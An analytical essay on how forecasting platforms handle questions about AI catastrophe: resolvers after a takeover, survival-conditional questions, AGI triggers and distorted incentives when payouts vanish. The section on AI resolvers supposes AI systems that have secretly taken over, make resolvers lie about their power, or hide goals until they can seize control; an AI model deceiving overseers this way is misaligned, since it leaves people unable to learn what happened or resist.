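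Polymarket settles markets through UMA, which accepts a proposed answer if nobody disputes it. That rule is sensible only while there are people who could object. If everyone had died but the computers kept running, an automated program could propose "No" on a market about whether AI had killed everyone, and that answer would stand after at most two days.

### A poll in 2100

Isaac King plans to resolve the Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* by polling philosophers, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), AI professionals, superintelligences and other experts in 2100, so that he doesn't have to decide what happened. He will ask them what probability people should have assigned in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The market was at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders.

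This is a valuation question. Its advantage is that it produces a probability, whereas the outcome only shows whether the catastrophe happened. A commenter, Camille Perrin, objected that hindsight bias would be enormous. The poll can take place only if there was no catastrophe, so respondents may conclude that the danger was never serious. Another commenter replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias.

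Survival could lower the answer even if the experts reasoned perfectly. Suppose that in 2023 two theories were equally plausible. On one, AI had a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe, and on the other a 5% chance. The right probability in 2023 would have been 47.5%. In 2100 the experts know that humanity survived, which is much likelier on the second theory. The first theory's probability is now

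(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

and averaging the two theories with their new weights gives a risk of about 13%. Both numbers are reasonable answers to different questions. The 47.5% uses only what people knew in 2023, and the 13% also uses what happened later. King's wording doesn't specify which he wants, so his experts could agree about everything and still answer differently.

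King is unlikely to be alive in 2100, and a trader asked how the market should then resolve. The reply was that whoever is in charge of resolving markets should run the poll as closely as they can to how King would have run it. This rule is sensible in most futures. After an AI takeover, however, whoever is in charge might be an AI system, and it might poll copies of itself. If people had survived in misery, those copies would be judging whether they had caused a fate worse than extinction.

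### AI systems as resolvers

An AI resolver could survive events that kill people, and it is much cheaper than a human one. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that a person with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully.

Bosse and colleagues built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. To resolve each question, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web separately, one with a different prompt from the other two. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

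An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the resolutions and found four errors. Treating every error rate as equally likely before the check gives an estimated rate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%, because the sample was small.

Two of the four errors were wrong yes-or-no answers, and the other two were questions the system should have annulled. Only three of the 100 questions needed annulment, so the system missed two of the three. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources. Missed annulments matter little in an ordinary year, but after a takeover they could be the most common error, because the assumptions behind thousands of questions would have failed at once.

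The system also had trouble confirming that something had not happened. A lack of news is good evidence that a major event, such as a US attack on Greenland, didn't occur. It isn't good evidence for obscure events, and the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury had added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. If journalists had stopped publishing because they were dead or under AI control, the same reasoning could fail for even the largest events, and a resolver that found no reports of a catastrophe might conclude that there hadn't been one.

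Other tests found higher error rates. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right answer on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions, and on 99.7% of those about sports results. UMA's own bot was right on 75%, partly because it answered many questions before their deadlines. Of the answers that people gave UMA, 98.2% were correct. Wen and colleagues tested models only on markets that people had disputed, and the best model agreed with the token holders' decision 89.6% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the voters, so if someone had bought the vote for a wrong answer, a model that agreed with it would also be wrong.

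Using several models together adds little accuracy. On 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, Kota's three models were each right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it reached only 82.9%. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to the answers of models that were confidently wrong. These results are a concern for any market with a panel of AI judges, including Peter McCluskey's.

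Kota proposes letting the models settle only the questions on which they are unanimous and confident, and leaving the rest to people. The models were right on 97.9% of those questions, which made up 47% of the total. This division is sensible today, but after a catastrophe there might be no one to resolve the harder questions.

AI companies have since released much better models, so error rates are probably lower now. Metaculus' *MiniBench* already consists of fully automated tournaments for forecasting bots, though automation somewhat lowers question quality. Metaculus (2023) has a question on when AI will resolve its binary questions. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 70% chance that this would happen by 2030, up from 66% about a year earlier, and an 85% chance by 2035.

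### An AI resolver after a takeover

Kendiukhov lists Jonathan Ray's Manifold market *If AI wipes out humanity, will it resolve applicable markets correctly?*, which is partly a joke. If an AI killed everyone and then resolved this market yes, that would not be evidence that it had resolved the others correctly. An AI that had resolved all the others falsely could also resolve this one yes, and nobody would be alive to check.

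The idea is more useful when some people survive, but the 4.9% error rate comes from questions on which the resolver had nothing to gain by lying. If AI systems had secretly taken over and controlled the resolver, it would answer no to "Have AI systems taken over?" An honest resolver would also answer no if there had been no takeover. People who can't tell which resolver they have therefore learn nothing from a no, however well the system did on past questions. A yes would be more informative, since AI systems hiding a takeover would have reason to keep their resolver from announcing it.

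On many other questions, AI systems in control would have no reason to lie. They might report truthfully whether disease X still existed, or who had won a chess tournament. A forecaster should therefore trust an AI resolver least on questions about the AI systems' own power and on questions whose true answers might lead people to resist.

A platform could try to protect its resolver by storing an offline copy of a model from before the takeover and using only that copy, so that newer AI systems couldn't retrain it. But the stored model might already have the same hidden goals, as with an AI system that behaves well until it can take over. Even if it were honest, someone would have to give it evidence from records that other AI systems controlled.

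## Conditional questions and questions cancelled if humanity does not survive

A clause that cancels a question if everyone dies removes forecasters' reason to consider futures in which that happens, so the number published today becomes the probability of the event given that humanity survives.

### What annulment does to a probability

Suppose a question about an event X resolves N/A unless humanity survives, and call survival S. A forecaster who reports q gets a logarithmic score if people survive and no score if they don't. The expected score is

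P(X and S) · ln(q) + P(not X and S) · ln(1 − q)

The futures without survival contribute nothing, whatever the forecaster reports. The sum is largest when

q = P(X and S) / P(S) = P(X | S)

which is the probability of X given survival. The same holds in a market. A trader who buys a yes share at price c gains 1 − c if X happens and people survive, loses c if X doesn't happen and people survive, and otherwise gets a refund. The trader breaks even when c equals P(X | S). Either way, the result is a survival-conditional forecast, a probability that counts only the futures in which people are still there to settle the question.

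For example, let X be "a factory is operating on the Moon by 2060", and suppose a forecaster believes the following.

| Future | Probability | Chance of X | Contribution to P(X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advanced AI | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Advanced AI under human control | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| AI takeover | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The contributions add up to 0.59. With the same beliefs, the forecaster should report (0.04 + 0.36)/0.8 = 0.50 if the question resolves N/A after a takeover, or 0.40 if a takeover counts as a no, perhaps because the criteria require humans to own the factory.

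A clause that covers only extinction has a smaller effect. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, and the factory was equally likely whether or not the takeover killed everyone, the clause would remove 0.1 of the probability and the answer would be (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.095)/0.9 = 0.55.

In general, the clause shifts the forecast by

P(X) − P(X | S) = P(not S) · [P(X | not S) − P(X | S)]

For the Moon factory, with a takeover counting as "not S", this is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.09. The shift is small if catastrophe is unlikely, or if X is about as likely with a catastrophe as without one. Readers who want P(X) need both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of X after one, and platforms rarely ask for the second.

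The clause can also make changes in a forecast over time misleading. If the forecaster loses confidence in human control and moves 0.2 of probability from controlled AI to takeover, P(X) rises slightly, to 0.60, but the annulled version falls from 0.50 to 0.22/0.6, or about 0.37. A reader might think something had gone wrong with the Moon program.

Resolving a question N/A after a takeover also distorts forecasts of AI progress. This forecaster gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving both before and after the loss of confidence. On a question with an N/A clause, however, the forecaster's answer would fall from 50% to 33%, so someone who had become more afraid of advanced AI would seem to expect it less. Traders who ignore futures in which they are dead can cause the same distortion even when the question has no such clause.

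### The clause in use

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Forecasters should assume AGI does not cause human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, a staff member's announcement of the series, gives a personal p(doom) of around 60%, but says that humanity, if it survives, would face even more important changes of direction and should plan for them.

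A survival-conditional forecast is the right one for that purpose, because an official designing unemployment benefits for a world with AGI doesn't need to plan for futures without people. But the numbers are easy to misread outside the series. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 8.79 billion biological humans five years after AGI. The question's headline doesn't mention the condition. Someone who gave extinction a 60% chance within those five years could agree with that figure, although their unconditional median would be zero.

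The condition also allows for some AI takeovers. If AI systems took over and kept 6,000 people alive, humanity would not be extinct and the population question would resolve to 6,000. The condition cannot apply to will_aldred's question about whether humans will be extinct, because that question could then only resolve no. Its forecast was 1% in the second half of 2026.

Elspeth's Manifold market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 resolves N/A if a superintelligence kills everyone. Some time after July 2025, traders gave 42% to an AI winter, 30% to benign superintelligence, 15% to an effective international moratorium and 13% to other reasons. These percentages are conditional on humanity surviving, so a trader who agreed with them and gave extinction a 20% chance would put benign superintelligence at 0.8 × 30%, or 24%, overall.

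Even that 24% would include superintelligences that people could not trust. In July 2025 Elspeth clarified that the Manifold market resolves to "Benign superintelligence" if a superintelligence exists and humanity is alive, even if the system is malign or has killed many people. This rule conflicts with the original description of "Other", which includes a superintelligence that people have boxed in without making it benign. "AI winter" is similarly broad, and now covers any future in which people are alive and politics hasn't significantly restrained AI, even if superintelligence is still a realistic possibility. A trader could therefore buy "AI winter" while expecting rapid progress up to 2035.

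Matthew Barnett's market on whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong about AI doom has a better reason for its extinction clause, since Yudkowsky can't admit anything if he is dead. A 24-month period begins when human labour's share of world output falls below the share paid to AI systems at least as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If some people survive those 24 months and Yudkowsky makes no clear public admission, the market resolves no.

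In or before March 2025, Manifold listed the chance of an admission at 34%. The clause removes only the futures in which Yudkowsky's prediction comes completely true on time. If AI killed 99% of people, including Yudkowsky, the market would resolve no, just as it would if he were alive and wrong but refused to admit it. The trigger condition might also never be met after a takeover, because AI systems that controlled the economy might not pay anyone for their work, and there might be nobody to publish the estimate that the criteria require.

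### What counts as AGI

All the questions in the *Five Years After AGI* series depend on an AGI trigger, the clause or linked question that determines when AGI counts as having arrived. Two long-running Metaculus questions can serve as triggers, one about a "weakly general" AI system and one about a "general" one. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
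| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, from a defunct chatbot contest | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | 90% mean accuracy on a question set covering many subjects |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the exam pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, on the first answer |
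| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 model of a Ferrari from instructions |

Critics complain that these are lists of tasks, and that a system could pass them all without being general. A company could train one neural network on exam problems, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the network might be no better at anything else. Defenders reply that the system has to be "unified". In Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, this means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while building the car. This requirement excludes a bundle of separate specialist programs, but not one network trained for exactly these tests.

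In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would find it absurd to use the term AGI for the system that triggers the Metaculus question's resolution, though only seven people had traded. The creator's rough standard is whether fundamental limitations would prevent the system from running a company, developing new medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war.

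The tests could also be too strict, because an AI system capable of taking over the world might still fail one that is irrelevant to takeover, such as playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the "weak" criteria because it was the only adversarial one. But in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted every test except the Atari game as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited a different OpenAI model with each of the other three, so his count doesn't show that one system could pass all of them.

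Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, after AI had helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture. In late 2024, the median date for weakly general AI on Metaculus was December 2026. By October 2025, forecasters on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) expected it in October 2027. In the second half of 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. By then, the median for general AI had moved from June 2033, where it stood in October 2025, to 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

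These dates suggest that the more demanding trigger could be met too late to be useful. Forecasters also expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be around January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added this way, but a superintelligence might already exist by the time an AI system assembles the Ferrari.

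A different definition can move the date much further. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes a definition from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median in spring 2026 was 2050, twenty years after Metaculus' date for general AI. Different people made the two forecasts, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition to score it by.

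The criteria of linked questions can also diverge. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% accuracy in every subject of the question set as well as the 90% average. By February 2026 the original required only the average, as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would pass this test on Metaculus and fail it under the copied text, even though the market is supposed to use the same criteria. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* linked to the Metaculus question but required "industry experts" to agree. One trader bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which those experts might well have ignored.

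### If the trigger fires late or never

will_aldred's question about extinction has a scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2036. For five years to pass by then, AGI has to arrive by the start of 2031. If the series takes its date from the general AI question, the median leaves less than two months to spare, and nearly half of the probability lies after the cutoff. AGI in October 2036, the upper quartile, would make the questions due in October 2041.

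Because Metaculus treats these dates as estimates, its administrators could let the questions run longer. If they annulled the questions instead, the forecasts would cover only futures in which AGI arrived early. A forecaster who thought early and late AGI equally likely, and expected a 10% chance of extinction from early AGI and 2% from late AGI, would then report 10% instead of 6%.

The trigger date can also be set retroactively. According to Manifold's copy, the general AI question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. It resolves to the date the system was first publicly described. If the three voters decided in 2034 that a system first described in 2029 qualified, the five years would already be over. Forecasters in 2033 may have thought they were predicting a distant future when the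 relevant date was only a year away.

If AGI never arrives, questions that assume it should be annulled, but someone has to decide when to stop waiting. The weakly general AI question doesn't close until 2200. Peter McCluskey's market on expert consensus avoids this with its 2050 cutoff, although its price then assumes that AGI arrives by that date. (Some markets use a fixed early date for a different purpose, to return traders' stakes before a catastrophe.)

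An AI takeover could prevent the trigger from occurring. Both questions require a public announcement, but a company might be using a system only internally when it escapes and takes control. If that system killed everyone, the five-year period in "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" would never have started. A question writer can reduce this problem by letting a panel declare that AGI has arrived without the listed tests, and by specifying that an AI takeover also counts as the trigger.

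### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland asked in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) how the risk from AI depends on when AGI arrives. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, falling in steps to 45% if it arrived after 2060. Weighting each figure by the chance of AGI arriving in that period gave an overall chance of 50.45%. A commenter asked how he defined AGI, and nobody in the thread answered.

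Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) turned this into a group of questions. In late 2025, the forecast chance of existential catastrophe was 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in 2060–2099. Combined with the dates that forecasters then gave for general AI, these forecasts imply at least a 23% chance of existential catastrophe from AGI arriving before mid-2045. The forecast on the extinction question in the *Five Years After AGI* series was only 2%. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction and can take longer than five years, but the gap is still large.

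Someone who wants to slow AI down could easily read these forecasts as evidence that delaying AGI from 2028 to 2045 would cut the risk from 50% to 16%. They don't support that conclusion. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. In a careful world, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and the risk is 10%. In a reckless world, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving early and the risk is 50%. The date itself makes no difference to the risk in either world. Yet the forecasts should be

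P(catastrophe | early) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42

P(catastrophe | late) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.18

Early AGI is a sign that the world is reckless. Forcing a reckless world to wait would leave its risk at 50%.

*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* distinguishes P(Y | X), the chance of Y in worlds where X happens, from P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. The two can differ even when X affects Y. If governments delayed AGI only when their studies showed that a delay would help a lot, judging by the worlds with delays would overstate how useful a delay usually is.

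Lifland's reasons for his forecasts include both kinds of connection. He thought longer timelines would leave more time for technical work, which is a causal claim. He also thought they were probably associated with more warning shots, meaning smaller incidents that alert people to the danger. Those incidents might cause the longer timelines, in which case delaying AGI by other means wouldn't produce them. The Metaculus forecasts combine the views of many people, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 50% to 16% the forecasters would attribute to the delay itself.

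The standard remedy is to randomize. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight suggests that a decision-maker roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does what they like. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. This market returns people's money 95% of the time without distorting the forecast, because the die roll is unrelated to the outcome. Extinction is related to the outcome, so annulling bets when it happens does distort the forecast.

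Nobody can randomize AGI's arrival date, so a link between early arrival and takeover could reflect a common cause, such as reckless development. Asking separate questions for careful and reckless worlds would help, but forecasters would need criteria for "reckless", and there could be other common causes. Question writers could instead ask forecasters how much a ten-year delay would reduce the risk, though no resolver could ever check the answer.

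Even the ordinary conditional forecasts are rarely checked against outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for observable conditions from forecasts for "counterfactual" conditions, which can't be observed. AGI can arrive for the first time in only one period, so at most one of the forecasts by arrival date can be scored. Metaculus likewise scores only the branch of a conditional pair that happened, as its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains. In late 2025, the group on AGI's arrival date still showed 50% for the case where AGI arrived by the end of 2024, although that condition had already failed.

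Resolving a question N/A if humanity goes extinct can mislead people about a policy even when the policy is chosen at random. Suppose that if AI companies race, there is a 50% chance of extinction, a 45% chance of an economic boom and a 5% chance of stagnation. If they cooperate, the chances are 10%, 63% and 27%. When extinction is excluded, the probability of a boom is 45/50, or 90%, under racing and 63/90, or 70%, under cooperation. Racing looks better because most of its bad outcomes are extinctions, which the question doesn't count, although cooperation is more likely to produce a boom and much less likely to cause extinction.

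## Incentives when no one can collect a reward after the catastrophe

A question can produce distorted forecasts even if its criteria don't mention extinction, because forecasters who expect a score or payout to be worth less to them after a catastrophe do best by reporting forecasts they don't believe.

### The report that earns the best score

Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has probability p. A score received after it would be worth only a fraction w of its normal value, because the forecaster might be dead, the website might be gone, or nobody might care about forecasting any more. Under the logarithmic score, a report of q then has an expected value of

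w · p · ln(q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

This is largest when wp/q equals (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives

q = wp / (1 − p + wp)

A forecaster who cares as much about their score after a catastrophe as they do otherwise (w = 1) does best by reporting p, the probability they actually assign to the catastrophe. A forecaster who believes 10% and gives post-catastrophe scores a fifth of the weight (w = 0.2) should report 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. If they give those scores no weight (w = 0), the best report is 0, which on Metaculus means the minimum of 0.1%.

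The formula multiplies the odds of catastrophe by w, so a reader who knew w could calculate the forecaster's actual belief. A published forecast of 1% would mean a belief of 1% if w were 1, about 5% if w were 0.2, and about 17% if w were 0.05. But forecasters don't publish their w, and it probably varies a lot between them.

Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help. The Brier score leads to the same q, and Hoga and Lehmann (2026) explain in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that any strictly proper rule generally stops being proper once some outcomes count for more than others. Forecasts aren't distorted if every outcome loses value equally. For example, most people forecasting events in 2100 will be dead by then whatever happens, so they have less reason to work hard on the forecast but no reason to report a probability they don't believe.

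Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the employee is paid at the end of that quarter, and only if the firm survives, the employee's best answer is zero, whatever the true risk.

### Events that can happen early

Impatience can push forecasts up instead. "Will AI kill a billion people by 2060?" could resolve yes next year, but it can't resolve no until 2060. A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore cares more about being right if the answer is yes.

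Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. He reasoned that he would get a lot of points if it did. If it didn't, the question would probably take five years to resolve, and by then he wouldn't care about his score.

Hoga and Lehmann found the same pattern in Metaculus data. They compared 775 questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 that could resolve yes early. Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. They then compared each of 202 forecasters' predictions across the two types of question, adjusting for topic. Events with a true frequency of 30% got an average forecast of 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on those that could resolve early.

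Forecasters might simply expect change too soon. Hoga and Lehmann doubt this because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen. That rules out a general habit of giving high numbers, but people who expect change too soon would also give forecasts that are too low on those questions. Most of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, so the effect on a question about 2060 could be much larger.

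If some people survive the catastrophe, w can combine both effects. Suppose a forecaster discounts the future by 5% a year and expects any catastrophe to come ten years before the deadline. The early score is worth 1.05^10, or 1.63, times as much as one at the deadline. If living through the catastrophe multiplies that value by 0.2, the combined w is about 0.33, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would report 3.5%. The two effects would cancel if the catastrophe came about 33 years before the deadline. They never cancel with extinction, because w is 0 whenever it happens.

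Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to score everyone on a fixed date. On a question about AI catastrophe, that would remove the upward bias but leave the downward one.

### Why a doom market can stand at 18%

Markets are different because traders stake money in advance. Suppose a market on human extinction has four years to run, and a trader has no use for money after death. A YES share is worthless to hold until resolution because it pays only when the trader is dead, while a NO share pays 1 if everyone survives.

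The trader could instead invest the money elsewhere at 5% a year. That investment would also be useless after extinction, so the chance of extinction drops out of the comparison. The trader should buy NO only below

1 / 1.05^4 ≈ 0.82

When NO trades at 0.82, YES trades at about 18%. Below that price, such traders gain nothing by pushing YES lower or by buying and holding it. The price can therefore stay anywhere between 0 and 18%, whatever traders believe. A price of 18% is nine times too high if they think the risk is 2%, and far too low if they think it is 50%.

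The same thing happens in markets without any catastrophe. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months NO traded around $0.96, which implies a 4% chance of his return. Buying NO would have earned 4.2%, but the money would have been locked up for most of the year. Gebele and Matthes also found that contracts nearly certain to pay tended to be cheaper the longer they had to run. Adjusting for the delay removed roughly 48–88% of that pattern.

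Locking up traders' money until a market resolves biases prices towards 50%. At a price of 20%, a YES buyer locks up 0.20 per share and a NO buyer locks up 0.80, so waiting costs the NO buyer four times as much. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reports that earlier research on the prediction market Intrade found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. In Maresca's own simulation, which used language models as traders, lengthening a market from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias. The Intrade biases might be larger because real traders are less patient than the models, or because they partly reflect how little anyone knows about distant events.

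Paying interest on traders' positions makes prices on most long-dated questions more accurate, and in the simulation it removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. In an extinction market, however, interest removes the only thing keeping the price of YES up. If the market paid 4% a year, as Polymarket does on selected long-dated positions, the 18% ceiling would drop to about 4%. If it paid the full 5%, the ceiling would be 0, and traders who cared only about payouts would push YES to 0 even if they all expected to die.

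### Manifold's loans

For Manifold's traders, the alternative to a long-term market is usually a shorter one. One trader with a net worth of about 121,000 mana reported making about 4,000 a month, or more than 3%. An extra bet probably earns less than that, but even at 20% a year, the ceiling on the price of a four-year extinction market would be 52%.

Manifold has tried to reduce this cost with loans. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a system that lent traders 1% of the mana still locked in a bet each day, interest-free, to be repaid when the market resolved. After a year, about 97% of the stake was available for other bets. For the trader who can earn 5% elsewhere, this raises the value of a NO share from 0.82 to about 0.98 and lowers the ceiling on YES from 18% to about 1.6%.

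According to the essay, loans can't remove the cost completely because the trader always pays first and gets the mana back later. In its example, a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day bets 100 mana on a fair coin that will be flipped in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana without loans, −6.6 with them and −0.07 with interest of 1% a day. Loans help little here because the week ends before much mana has come back. They help much more on markets that last for years.

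In January 2026 Manifold changed the system several times. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), it introduced margin loans, which users can take at any time for 0.03% a day, and paid 5% annual interest on positions. It soon dropped the interest, partly because users had created fake markets to collect it, and brought back the free daily loans. Manifold capped a user's total loans at their net worth, and loans on any one market at 5% of that amount.

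The total limit brings back part of the problem, because once traders have borrowed all they can, a new long-term bet locks up mana that they can't replace. The trader with 121,000 mana had already borrowed about 126,000 and saw a return of more than 5% on a three-year market, but couldn't invest in it. Margin loans don't help much, because their interest of 0.03% a day compounds to nearly 12% a year. Someone who borrowed at that rate for four years to bet NO on extinction would profit only if YES was trading above about 35% when they bet.

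These ceilings limit which prices could persist but don't predict which prices traders will choose. In a comment on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a Manifold user argued that most people aren't very sensitive to small differences in expected value, and that they avoid long-term markets mainly because they get no feedback for years and can't be sure Manifold will still exist in 2029. If so, loans and interest won't attract many more traders to questions about AI catastrophe.

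### Ordinary questions with distant deadlines

Traders who disregard futures in which they are dead also distort market forecasts on questions unrelated to AI. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows that such a trader should value a share at the forecast conditional on survival, even if the criteria don't mention survival. The essay treats extinction as if it returned the trader's stake, acknowledges that this is false, and suggests betting with borrowed money. A trader who would otherwise keep the money in a bank doesn't need the loan, since a bank balance is equally useless after extinction.

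The distortion can make a forecast too low or too high. Suppose the question is "Will disease X be cured by 2040?" and a forecaster gives extinction by then a 20% chance, and a cure a 30% chance if people survive. Extinction satisfies the "no new human cases" wording, so under that wording the forecaster's probability of a yes resolution is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. If the criteria require a regulator's approval and extinction would prevent that, it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. A forecaster who cares only about futures with survivors reports 30% in both cases, which is 14 points too low in the first and 6 points too high in the second.

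The effect is much smaller when the deadline is near. In the essay's example, the assumed chance of extinction in 2025 is 3%, falling to 0.2% if China invades Taiwan, because an invasion would disrupt the supply of AI chips. A share priced at 9 cents would then be worth 9.27 cents. With a deadline of 2040 and a much higher chance of extinction, the correction could be several percentage points.

For extinction to weaken traders' incentives, it also has to come before the market pays out. In the essay's hypothetical example, a button launches every nuclear weapon three weeks after someone presses it. A market on whether the US president will press it would settle within those three weeks, so traders would still lose money on wrong bets.

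It is often hard to tell which way to correct a price. A law on AI safety might indicate careful government, and so a lower risk of extinction. Or governments might pass such laws mainly when AI has become frightening, which would suggest a higher risk. The essay considers both possibilities and concludes that a trader would need separate estimates of the risk with and without the law.

Money can also change in value for a bettor who survives. An Australian commenter on the essay expected Australia's government to keep working after a nuclear war, which would make a payout worth more there than in most countries. But prediction markets mostly pay in US dollars, so the commenter hesitated to bet. Someone who expects AI to take their job might value money more after that happens. Their w would be above 1, and they might buy YES on rapid AI progress as insurance.

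### Whether forecasters act on these incentives

A commenter under jzima's Metaculus question on extinction by 2100 wrote, in what they called a "pseudo humorous comment", that the optimal strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability. If humanity survived, the forecaster would get the most points, and if it didn't, nobody would be interested in the result.

The joke is formally correct, since w is 0, but the expected reward for following it is tiny. One person discussing the comment put the chance at about one in 10,000 that a given forecaster would be alive in 2100, Metaculus would still exist, and the forecaster would still care about the points. Even a slight preference for honesty should outweigh so small a reward. The same person conceded that the argument for shading forecasts is stronger for questions with nearer deadlines, where forecasters can expect to see their scores.

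If all forecasters were trying to maximize their points, it would be hard to explain some Metaculus forecasts, such as the late-2025 figure of 50% for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2025–2029. A points-maximizer with w = 0.2 would report 50% only if they believed the probability was 83%. More likely, many of these forecasters gave their honest opinion. Hoga and Lehmann likewise suspect that people trade off honesty against reward, and so distort their forecasts less than someone who cared only about reward would.

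Low forecasts are harder to interpret because an honest optimist and a strategic pessimist can both enter 1% on jzima's question, and readers can't tell from the number which of them entered it.

A commenter on Manifold called doom markets polls weighted by mana, the site's play money, which describes how they work when payouts don't matter. Defenders of such markets reply that people answer in good faith because only play money is at stake. One defender added that Metaculus, Manifold and expert surveys all gave figures of 5–10%, so none of them could be badly biased. Another person objected that this agreement shows only that the sources are correlated. Traders can read the surveys before they bet. Even if people do answer in good faith, the market is still working as a poll, without the rewards that are supposed to make markets better than polls.

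The creator of a Manifold market on human extinction before 2030 was not surprised that its price was lower than that of a market on AI wiping out humanity. He blamed this partly on misaligned incentives and partly on the common mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a general one. If the two markets have the same deadline, their prices are contradictory, because AI can't wipe out humanity without humanity going extinct. Normally a trader would buy YES on extinction and NO on the AI market. But a YES bet on extinction pays only after everyone is dead, so a trader who values money only while alive has no reason to buy it and push the price up.

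Traders could still collect on a yes resolution of the extinction market if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, because only biological humans count as survivors.

Even when forecasters answer in good faith, nobody learns who was right. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that markets might survive some catastrophes, and that the bigger problem is how little they do to keep people's estimates of existential risk accurate. Suppose one honest forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives, their log scores are −0.01 and −0.11. The first forecaster ranks higher in every future where forecasts are scored, even if the true risk was 10%. Similarly, mana on Manifold can only move from pessimists to optimists, which gives the optimists more to bet with next time.

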